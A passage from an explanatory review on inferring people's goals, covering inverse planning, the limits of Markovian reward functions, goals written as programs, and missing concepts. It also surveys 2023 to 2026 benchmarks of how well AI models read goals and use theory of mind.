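Even with a perfect model of human mistakes, an observer could infer only the goals it can represent. In most studies so far, researchers gave the observer either a short list of goals, such as three gems, or a reward function with a fixed set of features. Many human goals fit neither form. People want things that nobody thought to list, that depend on what happened earlier, or that involve something the machine has no concept of. Sometimes they haven't decided what they want.

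### Guessing a goal that isn't on the list

When a friend gets up and walks to the kitchen, we think of a snack or a cup of tea without going through everything a person could do there. Inverse planning simulates an agent pursuing every candidate goal, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates. That number can be large even in a simple game. In Block Words, where a player spells a word by stacking lettered blocks, 9 to 11 blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words.

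*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, which Zhi-Xuan and others published in 2024, proposes that people let the actions they have seen bring a few goals to mind, then check whether those goals make sense. The suggestions come from *subgoals*, the parts of a goal that the agent has already achieved. A boiled kettle suggests tea. In Block Words, the subgoals are partly built words, and the model repeats three steps after every move:

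- It completes the letters that the player has just stacked into a few whole words, using statistics about which letters go together in English.
- For each word, it simulates a player with limited planning who wants to spell that word, and calculates how likely this player would be to make the moves seen so far.
- It gives more weight to the words that explain the moves well and keeps only a handful.

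The model proposes some words more often than others, and it corrects for this. If it proposes one word ten times as often as another, each proposal of the first word counts a tenth as much. Otherwise a word would gain credit just for being proposed often.

Suppose the player puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*. The model may propose "pink". If the player then puts *t* on top of *p*, "pink" still fits the letters "ink", but a player spelling that word would have to take the *t* off again. If that wastes two moves, then with β = 1 such a player is only exp(−2), or about 0.14, times as likely to put *t* there as to move straight towards "pink", so the model will probably drop the word.

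To test the model, the researchers showed 100 adults films of blocks being stacked and let them guess any English word of three to eight letters. Each person saw 8 of 16 films and could add or remove guesses at every pause. A correct guess earned more when the person had fewer guesses listed. The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses because the participants had never changed their guesses or had only added to them.

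They compared people's guesses with the model's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The model scored 0.35 when it kept only two guesses at a time. Completing the letters without checking the moves scored about 0.30, and exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other, so the model leaves a good deal of what people did unexplained.

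These gaps are small, but particular films show why both steps matter. In one, the player put *m* on top of *f*, which would be a strange move for someone spelling "make" or "fake". People and the model both switched to "take", but letter completion alone did not. In another, the early moves misleadingly suggested "atom" and "custom". People and the two-guess model held on to these words for too long, but exact inference did not. A machine built to help people might therefore do better if it kept more guesses than people apparently do.

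The method can consider many more goals than three gems, but it still needs a dictionary. If the player were spelling a Polish surname, the model could only propose English words. Outside word games, someone would also have to supply statistics on which subgoals go together, which the researchers hope to extract from language models.

### Goals that depend on the past

A longer list of goals doesn't help if the machine represents each one in too simple a form. The usual reward function is Markovian, which means it scores the current state and action without regard to what came before.

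Suppose a woman has one drink at her morning break and another at her afternoon break. She likes variety, so she wants one tea and one coffee each day, in either order. The state records only which break it is. Let morning tea be worth *a*, morning coffee *b*, afternoon tea *c* and afternoon coffee *d*.

| Her day | Total reward | Does it suit her? |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, then coffee | a + d | Yes |
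| Coffee, then tea | b + c | Yes |
| Tea twice | a + c | No |
| Coffee twice | b + d | No |

The scores of the two days that suit her add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the scores of the two that don't, so the two good days can't both score higher than the two bad ones, whatever the four numbers are. A discount factor doesn't change this, because it only shrinks *c* and *d*. An observer who watched her for months would see her choose tea at half of the morning breaks and half of the afternoon ones, conclude that she doesn't mind which drink she has, and perhaps bring her tea at both breaks, which doesn't suit her.

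This is an everyday version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. They also generated random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, in small worlds that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markovian reward function that could express them. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Even when a task is expressible in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them.

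If the state also includes the morning drink, a reward of 1 for having something different in the afternoon captures her goal. But the designer has to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and recording the whole past soon becomes impractical, since ten breaks with two drinks to choose from already give 1,024 possible histories.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three families of goals that are hard to express with such rewards. Skalse and Abate require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because in a complicated world a machine will rarely find the best policy and must choose sensibly among the others.

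The first family consists of goals that combine several aims. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can replace several only if the overall goal is a weighted sum of them. For example, a father sharing ten sweets between two children might want the child with fewer to have as many as possible, so he gives them five each. If he maximised a weighted sum of their sweets instead, he would give all ten to the child with the larger weight. If the weights were equal, every split would be equally good. The same problem affects goals with a threshold, such as driving as fast as possible once the journey is safe enough.

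People also dislike risk. Most would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists represent this by giving each extra dollar less value than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that a Markovian reward function can't generally represent the same attitude toward the total reward collected over time, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which the state may not include.

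The remaining family concerns what an agent *could* do. An agent instructed to "always be able to return to where you started" must keep a way back open but need not use it. A designer who knew a building's plan could list every room with no way out and attach a penalty to each, but the same instruction would require a new list in the next building.

Specialised algorithms exist for some goals in all three families, so machines can pursue such goals once somebody has stated them. Inferring them is harder, because most methods of learning rewards from people assume a single Markovian reward function. Errors from this assumption may also go unnoticed, because any policy that always takes the same action in the same state can be fitted by some reward function. A learned reward function could fit a cautious person's behaviour perfectly and be wrong only about how to rank options that the person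 never took. Nobody has yet established how much harm such an approximation can do.

### Goals as short programs

Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reducing every goal to a reward function is inadequate, both for people specifying goals to machines and for agents that set their own goals. An alternative is to write a goal as a short program that scores a whole record of behaviour. The woman's goal would take one line, which returns 1 if the day contains a tea and a coffee. A program could also express the father's goal by returning the smaller of the two children's totals. Being able to return to the start is harder to express. The program would also need a model of the building, because a record of where somebody went doesn't show where they could have gone.

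Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, tested whether programs can capture goals that people make up. They asked people to invent single-player games for a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, and collected 98 games. They then translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Every program has a section on what the player should do and another on how to score the game, and some add instructions for setting up the room or ending the game. Words such as "then" and "until" put events in order, as in "throw the ball so that it hits the wall, then catch it".

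The translations show how a limited vocabulary can produce many different goals. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 kinds of building block. The five most common made up nearly half of all uses, and 63 appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about objects. People mostly threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

The researchers next wrote a program that invents games. It learned to tell the human games from scrambled versions of them, then repeatedly altered and recombined games, keeping the ones that looked most human while maintaining variety. A new group of 100 people rated a mixture of human and invented games without knowing which were which. When an invented game was of the same general type as some human game, its ratings for fun, human-likeness and five other qualities did not differ significantly from those of the human games. The raters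 found invented games of new types less human-like and harder to understand. One, for instance, rewarded players for stacking blocks and took points away for landing golf balls in a bin. The program could produce sensible parts but sometimes combined parts that don't belong together, a mismatch that people easily recognise.

While that study was about inventing goals, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of program to infer them. Participants launched a ball into a scene containing bins, conveyor belts and portals, made up goals for it, and demonstrated each goal at least six times. A language model translated the goals into draft programs, which the researchers corrected. One goal gave 10 points for landing the ball in the top bin and 5 for lifting it over the conveyor belts without touching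 the portal, and took away 5 for hitting the portal.

Each shot is defined only by a power from 1 to 100 and an angle from 0 to 359 degrees, so a computer could score all 36,000 possible shots under every goal. It spread some of each shot's score to neighbouring shots, so that a near miss still counted as evidence, then used the Boltzmann formula to turn the results into probabilities. The inferred goal was the one that made a participant's shots most probable.

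Davidson and colleagues tested this method on 354 goals. It chose among two to eight candidates at a time and did clearly better than chance for every number of candidates, though they describe it as far from perfect. It assumed that every shot was an attempt at the highest score, whereas people may miss or deliberately show a range of outcomes. The candidates were also goals that other participants had written for the same scene. Writing a new program to explain somebody's behaviour remains a task for future work. This is much harder because there is no limit to the number of possible programs, and a program such as "Score 1 for exactly these six shots" would fit the behaviour perfectly by describing it, without explaining it.

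Both studies asked for goals with a clear score, which favours representing goals as programs. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a program for "I want to do well in school". A program that counted top grades would give a high score to a pupil who got them by cheating. They suggest representing such a goal as a probability distribution over many programs. The distribution would express uncertainty about what the pupil means, but each program in it would still have to use concepts that the machine has.

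### When the machine lacks the concept

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and its owner pushes the arm sideways to keep the coffee away from her laptop. The robot has no concept of a laptop, and its model includes only two goals she might have, a short path and a low path. The push has a probability of 0.02 if she wants a short path and 0.002 if she wants a low one. If the two goals start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the short path a probability of 0.02 / 0.022, or 91%.

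The robot is now confident of a goal that barely explains what she did, because Bayes' rule compares the candidate goals only with one another. If she had pushed at random in one of 20 directions, this push would have had a probability of 0.05, which is higher than under either goal.

Bobu and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without considering whether any of them is. They have the robot also estimate how well its hypotheses can explain what the person is doing, which they call *situational confidence*, and use that estimate to decide how to use the person's input. They applied the method to a seven-jointed robot arm that learned from demonstrations and from people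 pushing it while it moved.

The robot can measure this confidence by estimating the reliability parameter β instead of fixing it. For each goal, it looks for the value of β that best explains the push. If the push is worse than an average push for both goals, the best value is zero in each case. The push then has a probability of 0.05 under either goal, so the robot's beliefs stay at 50% each instead of wrongly favoring one.

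But a low β may mean either that the owner is clumsy or that she wants something the robot can't represent. Repeated pushes can help distinguish the two, since clumsy pushes should go in various directions, while pushes away from a laptop should follow a pattern. Even then, the robot can detect only that a concept is missing, and somebody still has to supply it.

The robot may also fail to notice that the true goal is missing from its set of candidates. If the laptop always sits on the left of the desk, "keep to the right" explains every push well, and the robot will be confident and correct until she moves the laptop. A richer set of candidate goals is more likely to contain the true one, but it also makes such accidental fits more common, so it is harder to detect when the true goal is missing. If the set could fit any behaviour, the robot's confidence would never be low.

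### When there is no settled preference to find

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and others, questions whether a machine should represent a person's goals as preferences. It argues that a ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean when they call something kind or cruel, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale.

A student torn between law and music probably doesn't value them equally. If she did, an extra $100 a year for lawyers should decide the matter, and it probably wouldn't. A reward function has to score one career above the other or score them the same, so it can't represent her attitude. Zhi-Xuan and Carroll's paper proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

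Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* and try to explain behaviour without assuming preferences. They suggest that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In their account, a person in effect asks what somebody like them would do in such a situation, and draws the answer from memory, culture and their surroundings.

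In one example from Leibo and colleagues, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. She will probably eat the apple, but if she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. An observer who didn't know about Bob's request might infer that Alice prefers bananas and buy her more of them. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, even "I am the kind of person who likes rock music" is something Alice constructs from her past and the groups she belongs to, and it could be different if she were among other people.

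They also cite research on bow makers among the Hadza, a people in Tanzania. Many of these experts explained their designs by saying that this was the Hadza way, and they didn't know about some of the trade-offs. An observer using inverse planning would credit them with weighing costs and benefits they had never considered. Leibo and colleagues think that deliberately choosing the option with the best consequences is a habit that some communities, such as economists and engineers, teach and enforce.

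Preference models still predict a great deal of behaviour, including taxi routes, and have improved Google Maps' recommendations. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect what people do and that preference-based theories can explain many of the same facts as pattern completion. They argue that pattern completion explains these facts more simply because nobody has to specify a utility function from outside.

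That claim is open to doubt, because the theory's one mechanism is a network trained on an enormous amount of human culture, which contains far more detail than the 22 features in the taxi model. Their objection to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is also too broad. They say that IRL can't account for somebody who switches from rock to electronic music, because it assumes a fixed reward function. Many versions do assume this, but Baker and colleagues' changing-goal model shows that an observer can allow for a change of mind. An observer could likewise treat Bob's request as part of the situation, without concluding that Alice's liking for apples has changed.

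The theory poses more of a challenge when an assistant's own behaviour is part of the context. If Alice has never thought about what kind of holiday she likes, the first three that an assistant suggests may shape her answer. Her choice will then be evidence of what she wants now, but poor evidence of what she would have wanted if the assistant had suggested others. For choices she makes often and in many settings, such as what to eat, it is reasonable to assume that she has stable preferences.

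### Letting a language model write the problem

A language model has read about laptops, holidays and saving apples for friends, so it could supply many of the concepts that a hand-built observer lacks. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, combine one with inverse planning in a system called LIRAS. Given a written description of a situation and a series of images, it works in four steps:

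- A language model turns the description into a small formal model of the world, with the types of object, the possible actions and their effects.
- The language model also writes a model of the agent, including the goals it might have, what it can see and which costs matter to it.
- A version of the language model that can read images converts each one into a formal description of the scene, from which the program works out the agent's actions.
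- A planner uses Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula to infer the agent's goals, beliefs or costs.

The researchers no longer have to build a new model by hand for every task. They tested LIRAS on the food-truck films described earlier, a task about an astronaut crossing different terrain to collect packages, and several versions of the maze with keys and gems. The table shows how closely its answers correlated with people's. The last column shows the results when the language model drew the conclusions itself from the same formal models.

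| Task | Planner draws the conclusions | Language model draws them |
|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| Gems: each key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gems: keys can be reused | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 |

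The planner evidently did work that the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could not. That model was small even for 2025, so the gap may not hold for newer ones. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model of the time, did about as well as LIRAS on several of the gem tasks without a planner, though not on the food trucks.

Changing one sentence in the instructions, about whether keys can be reused, changes what people infer from the same film. In one film, a player walks up a few squares and turns right, towards a blue key. If each key opens only one door, people think the player most likely wants gem B, because anyone after the other gems would have started with the closer blue keys on the left. If keys can be reused, the key on the right opens both doors on the way to gem A, so people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS shifted its answer as people did, while the language models that worked alone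 still favoured B.

The language model in LIRAS sometimes wrote faulty code or misread the images. Ying and colleagues reduced these errors by having it read each image one grid square at a time, and they had it try again until the whole program ran. But a program can run and still describe the wrong situation. If the program left out the rule that walls block the view, the planner would reason correctly from a false assumption about what the agent could see.

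The system also needed instructions that listed the possible actions and stated rules people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through buildings. It works only in worlds made of separate squares, and it can't yet properly handle competing agents. These tests also named or showed the possible goals, so we can't tell from them whether the language model would have generated the right one without that help.

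A related system, AutoToM, gives the language model a larger role. The language model both proposes which beliefs and goals to consider and estimates the probabilities. If the answer remains too uncertain, AutoToM adds more mental states to its model. AutoToM works from text, so Ying and colleagues had another model describe the films first. The descriptions were so often wrong or incomplete that AutoToM's conclusions were unreliable.

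## How well do current AI models read people's goals?

Researchers built most of the observers so far for one purpose and gave them a behavioural model and usually a list of goals. General-purpose AI models start with neither. They learn from large amounts of text, images and video, much of it about people trying to do things, so they may have learned to read goals without a built-in theory of how people choose. Because the models improve quickly, a test result means little unless we know which model produced it.

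### Babies and neural networks watch the same films

*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested 11-month-old infants and three neural networks on the same animations. These came from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of six tasks in which simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. In each task, the observer watches eight films of an agent behaving consistently, then two possible endings. One ending looks familiar but makes no sense given what the agent was doing, while the other looks new but makes sense.

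The researchers measured the infants' surprise by looking time and the networks' by the largest prediction error in each film. Two networks predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. All three had trained on thousands of similar films.

The first experiment gave 26 infants the Goal-Directed task, the Efficient-Agent task, or both. The second tested 58 infants over video calls, and 32 of them completed all six tasks. The table shows what the networks and the infants in the second experiment seemed to expect.

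| Task | Question | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Directed | Does the agent want the object or the place? | The object | One expected the place, two expected neither |
| Multi-Agent | Is the goal specific to one agent? | No clear expectation | No clear expectation |
| Inaccessible-Goal | Will the agent pick a new object if it can't reach the old one? | No clear expectation | One seemed to expect this |
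| Efficient-Agent | Will an efficient agent take a new short cut? | Yes | Yes |
| Inefficient-Agent | Will an agent that made needless detours now go straight? | Unclear | No |
| Instrumental-Action | Will the agent go for a key only when it needs one? | No clear expectation | They seemed to expect this |

The infants clearly passed two tasks, which are versions of Woodward's experiment with the toys and Gergely's with the barrier. Of these, the networks passed only the barrier task. Their apparent successes on other tasks probably have simpler explanations. In the task with the key, for example, they succeeded only when the barrier that the key opens was missing from the film. They failed when the barrier was there but not in the way, so they had not understood what the key was for.

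The claim that babies have something these networks lack therefore depends mainly on the Goal-Directed task. The infants' preference in that task was only just statistically significant, though it appeared in both experiments. Stojnić and colleagues also say that infants expect a previously inefficient agent to become efficient. The evidence for this is weaker, because the infants did not look significantly longer at the inefficient ending. The researchers rely instead on this result not differing significantly from the result for efficient agents.

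They also measured how closely each network's pattern of surprise matched the infants' across all six tasks. An imaginary observer that is never surprised matched the infants better than any of the networks, partly because the infants showed so little preference in most of the tasks.

A Bayesian program did much better on the benchmark, with near-perfect accuracy on most of the tasks, as Tan Zhi-Xuan and others reported in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022). The program uses the eight films to estimate how efficient an agent is and what it prefers, then rates how plausible each ending is. The benchmark defines a correct answer even for tasks in which infants showed no clear expectation, so a program that gets nearly everything right does better than the babies did. But the program's designers built in the ideas of goals and efficiency,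 which the networks had to learn from films. Stojnić and colleagues add that such methods are hard to apply to ordinary video, which has no labels showing which shapes are agents and which are objects.

The networks in this study were small and trained only on the benchmark's own films, so their failures are weak evidence about today's multimodal models, which can take in images or video as well as text.

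### What does someone wearing smart glasses want?

Suppose a woman in smart glasses drops a bottle into a recycling bin, then picks up a piece of polystyrene and stops. She probably wants to know whether polystyrene can go in too, and glasses that inferred this could look it up before she asked. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models can make inferences like this.

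Researchers at Meta prepared 165 scripts, each with a goal that an app could fulfil, and had 348 participants act them out while wearing glasses that recorded what they saw and heard. The resulting benchmark, WAGIBench, has 3,477 clips averaging about 30 seconds. Along with each clip, a model receives a transcript of any speech, invented data from apps such as a calendar and messages, and descriptions of earlier clips of the same person, much of which is irrelevant. In one example, the person has just finished on an elliptical machine, and an earlier clip shows that they like a guided recovery routine after running. The model has to identify both the habit and the change of exercise.

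In the multiple-choice version, the model picks the person's goal from four options. The wrong answers are unrelated to the real goal in some questions and similar to it in others. If the person wants to find out how to train a dog to sit, a similar wrong answer might be a search for uplifting dog videos. As a human baseline, 11 people answered questions about clips in which picture and sound were enough to identify the goal. They were right 97% of the time when the wrong answers were unrelated and 93% when they were similar. The best AI model in this comparison, which covered only Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family, scored 91% and 84%. On the full benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 87.7% and the largest Qwen model scored 87.6%.

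Scores were much lower when the models had to state the goal themselves. Another language model gave each answer 1 point if it was very relevant, half a point if it was borderline and 0 if it was irrelevant. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.55, the largest Qwen model 0.50, and the smallest models less than 0.25. Choosing from a list of four options is much easier because the observer only has to recognise the right goal, not think of it.

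It isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from the models, since Veerabadran and colleagues did not ask people to state the goals. Each clip has one official goal, but the behaviour often fits several. In a clip about a flower, for example, the person might want to look the flower up or send someone a picture of it. The marking accepts other relevant goals, but people disagree about relevance too. When human raters compared two suggested goals for the same clip, they agreed only 75% of the time on which was more relevant or that the two were equal. The language model that did the marking agreed with the raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

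Some of the errors came from poor information rather than poor reasoning. In one clip a man says he is looking for his keys, but the transcript the model received was empty. Adding the relevant speech, app data or history to the video raised scores by up to 30%. Small models did worse when they also received irrelevant data, while large ones were better at ignoring it.

The benchmark covers only part of what smart glasses would need to be helpful. About two thirds of the goals are searches. The clips also include only moments when the person is presumed to want help, so they don't test whether a model can recognize when not to offer it. All of the models tested are old by now.

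### Recognising a plan from some of its steps

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, avoided the difficulties of video by giving language models the problem in formal notation. Each model received a description of a small world, a list of possible goals, and some of the steps an agent had taken, in order but with gaps, and had to estimate how likely each goal was. "Zero-shot" means that the models had no examples to learn from. The worlds involved stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck, robots working in a dock, and a campus, which was the simplest and had only two possible goals.

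The researchers compared the models with a standard program that uses *landmarks*, which are steps required to reach a goal. The program calculates the share of each goal's landmarks that the agent has passed. For example, if making tea has three required steps and cooking pasta has four, someone who has boiled water and fetched a tea bag has done two of the three steps for tea but one of the four for pasta, so tea is the better guess.

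An answer counted as correct if the observer rated the true goal as most likely, alone or tied with others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all four worlds.

| Share of steps shown | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 67 | 47 | 44 | 3 |
| 50% | 69 | 77 | 45 | 36 | 7 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 79 | 45 | 25 |

When it sees few of the steps, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, appears to beat the landmark program because it names more goals. With a tenth of the steps, it rated an average of 4.9 goals as equally likely, compared with 1.3 for the program. If the point for including the right goal is divided by the number of goals named, GPT-OSS scores 28% and the program 39%. When both saw all the steps, GPT-OSS scored 94% on this stricter measure and the program 89%.

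GPT-4o hardly improved as it saw more of the plan. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of such worlds and made little use of the evidence. Its perfect score on the campus problems probably doesn't show, as they suggest, that general knowledge is enough when there are few goals. When shown a tenth of the steps, it named an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals, and naming both guarantees a correct answer. Its written explanations also often contradicted its answers. In one case, it wrote that none of the possible goals included a certain block, although several did.

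It is surprising that GPT-OSS did better than GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's most advanced model when the researchers ran the test. The most likely reason is that GPT-OSS reasoned more before answering. The researchers told the models to give their scores before explaining them, but GPT-OSS still produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, most of them presumably reasoning that came before the answer. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, hardly more than GPT-4o. The study therefore shows that GPT-5.4 is poor at this task when it answers without much reasoning, but not how well it would do with more. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned no answer at all.

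People did not take this test. The landmark program is a demanding standard for comparison, but it works only because someone has written out the possible goals and the effects of every action.

### Predicting what someone will do next

In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) tested models on 448 invented scenes: 320 written stories, 100 scenes with images and 28 videos with sound. The task is to choose a character's most likely next action from six options after each scene. In one scene, which works like the story of Max's chocolate, a woman's mug is moved to the cabinet while she looks away.

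People scored 98.5. The researchers tested five models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, in several ways. The table gives the average of all eight and the results for the two models that did best when they answered directly. (The scores are a version of percentage accuracy that gives equal weight to each of the six answer letters.)

| Method | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
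|---|---|---|---|
| Options only, without the scene | 31.3 | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| Written reasoning, then an answer | 74.6 | 79.2 | 77.4 |
| Most common answer from six attempts with reasoning | 77.9 | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Full step-by-step method | 87.9 | 90.7 | 90.1 |

In the full method, a program has the model work through the problem in stages:

- It describes the scene, including what each character believes, wants and feels.
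- It works out what the main character can see and knows.
- For each of the six options, it predicts how the action would change both the physical situation and what people think.
- It scores each option for whether it is physically possible, fits the character's state of mind and is socially appropriate. The program then picks the option with the best overall score.

The method involves no extra training, so the models already had most of the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it reliably when they answered directly. Removing the descriptions of people's minds lowered the average score from 87.9 to 75.8. The full method helped GPT-5.6 Sol most in scenes about relations between people, where its score rose from 66.5 to 92.9.

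To find the source of the remaining errors, Fei and Zhao replaced parts of GPT-5.6 Sol's work with correct descriptions written in advance. Correct predictions of what each action would lead to raised the model's score by 3.5 points, more than any other single correction. All the corrections together raised it to 97.0, close to the human score. The model's main weakness at the time of the test was therefore predicting what would happen after someone acted.

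These results are only indirect evidence about reading goals. In one of the paper's examples, the observer learns that Alice wants to delay Bob from finding a folder and has to choose what she should do, which is the reverse of inferring a goal from someone's actions. The scenes also have clearer answers than real life does, because the researchers kept only actions that they considered the single defensible choice, and the method gives credit for socially appropriate behaviour. Real people are sometimes rude or do things nobody would defend, and a model that does well here might still fail to predict that.

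### Does passing a test show a theory of mind?

Researchers have argued since early 2023 about whether language models have theory of mind. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave models stories like the one about Max, and others in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and has not looked inside. A reader who understands beliefs will say that the person expects chocolate. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do, while the oldest models solved none.

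In 2023, Tomer Ullman responded to an early version of Kosinski's paper with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one of his altered tasks, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed the bag held chocolate. This suggests that the model had recognised a familiar kind of story and given the usual answer. A person who answered this way would seem not to understand how what people see affects what they believe.

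The two findings are compatible, because a model can have some real ability and also take shortcuts. Ullman tested a weaker model than GPT-4, so his results don't show that later models fail in the same way. But later models might still rely on shortcuts, because the text they learn from includes the classic stories and many variations on them.

A second criticism is that asking what Max believes tests only what researchers now call *literal* theory of mind. It doesn't test *functional* theory of mind, the ability to use such knowledge when deciding what to do. A waiter who can say that a customer hasn't noticed the step, but lets him trip over it, has literal but not functional theory of mind. An assistant needs both, so several studies in 2026 tested how models act.

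#### Making someone believe something

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Max story by having the model take part and bring about a particular belief without telling anyone anything. To make Liam falsely believe that a clock is in the cupboard, the model can put the clock there while he watches, send him out of the room and then move it. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

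GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly matched them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and two older Claude models did worse. False beliefs were harder to create than true ones for all of the models and for the people. On tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well when it had to act as when it only had to answer questions about a finished story. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on these tasks were about one-eighth as high when it had to act.

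GPT-5 outperformed people, but they did not face quite the same task, because people used a click-and-drag screen while the models worked in text. GPT-5's success also depended more than people's did on whether the same problem was set in, say, a hospital or at a wedding, which should make no difference. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only talk about beliefs.

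#### Helping a partner who knows less

Models did far worse in Juneja, Lu and colleagues' *EnactToM* (2026), where several copies of a model work together in a simulated house. Each copy has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one copy might know which cupboard has to be open, while only another can reach it. To succeed, a copy has to realise what its partners don't know and use its messages to tell them. The researchers first checked that each task was solvable when every copy knew everything, so failures should reflect trouble dealing with what others know.

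On the hard half of the 300 tasks, none of the seven models solved any task in all three attempts. At the end of each attempt, the researchers asked the models directly what their partners knew, and on the hard tasks the answers were correct 45% of the time on average. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what others know but can't reliably use it.

The results for single attempts show a more complicated pattern. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for four of the models.

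| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: answering | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39 | 28 | 7 | 63 |
| Gemini Flash | 43 | 28 | 4 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18 | 18 | 3 | 44 |
| o3 | 13 | 34 | 5 | 53 |

On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models did better at acting than at answering questions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the criticism were right. The hard tasks are biased because the program that generated them worked mainly from examples that leading models had already failed. This selected for failures of action, not for difficult questions, and all four models answered better on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. The scores of zero show that these models can't reliably handle some coordination problems, but not how often such problems would come up in a real household.

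#### Choosing the same word as a stranger

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used a simpler game. Two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list without communicating. One plays a tailor, the other plays a surgeon, and the words are *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If each knows the other's job, both should choose *stitches*, which suits both of them.
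- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, both should choose *scalpel*. The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor should realise this.
- If neither knows the other's job, both should choose *bicycle*, the only word unconnected with either.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. In the third, it struggled unless instructed to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models did much worse, often because they chose the word that suited their own job. But nearly all of these were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. People have not played this game, and it's doubtful that most would choose *bicycle* in the third situation. A surgeon who doesn't know that the other player is a tailor can't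 be sure which words suit that player, and may choose the word that stands out to a surgeon.

#### Inferring a belief or only using one

The most informative test of goal inference separates a model's ability to work out another player's state of mind from its ability to use that knowledge. In Xie, Zhao and Wilson's *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a model plays repeated rounds of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. A good opponent learns from the model's choices and tries to predict the next one. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew exactly what each one "believed" about the model at every moment.

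When told the opponent's current belief, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 96% of 54 decisions, up from 67%. When it had to work out the belief from earlier rounds, its estimates had more than twice the squared error of always answering 50%. A model can evidently play better without understanding its opponent better. Training improved the play of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, but its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were still worse than always answering 50%.

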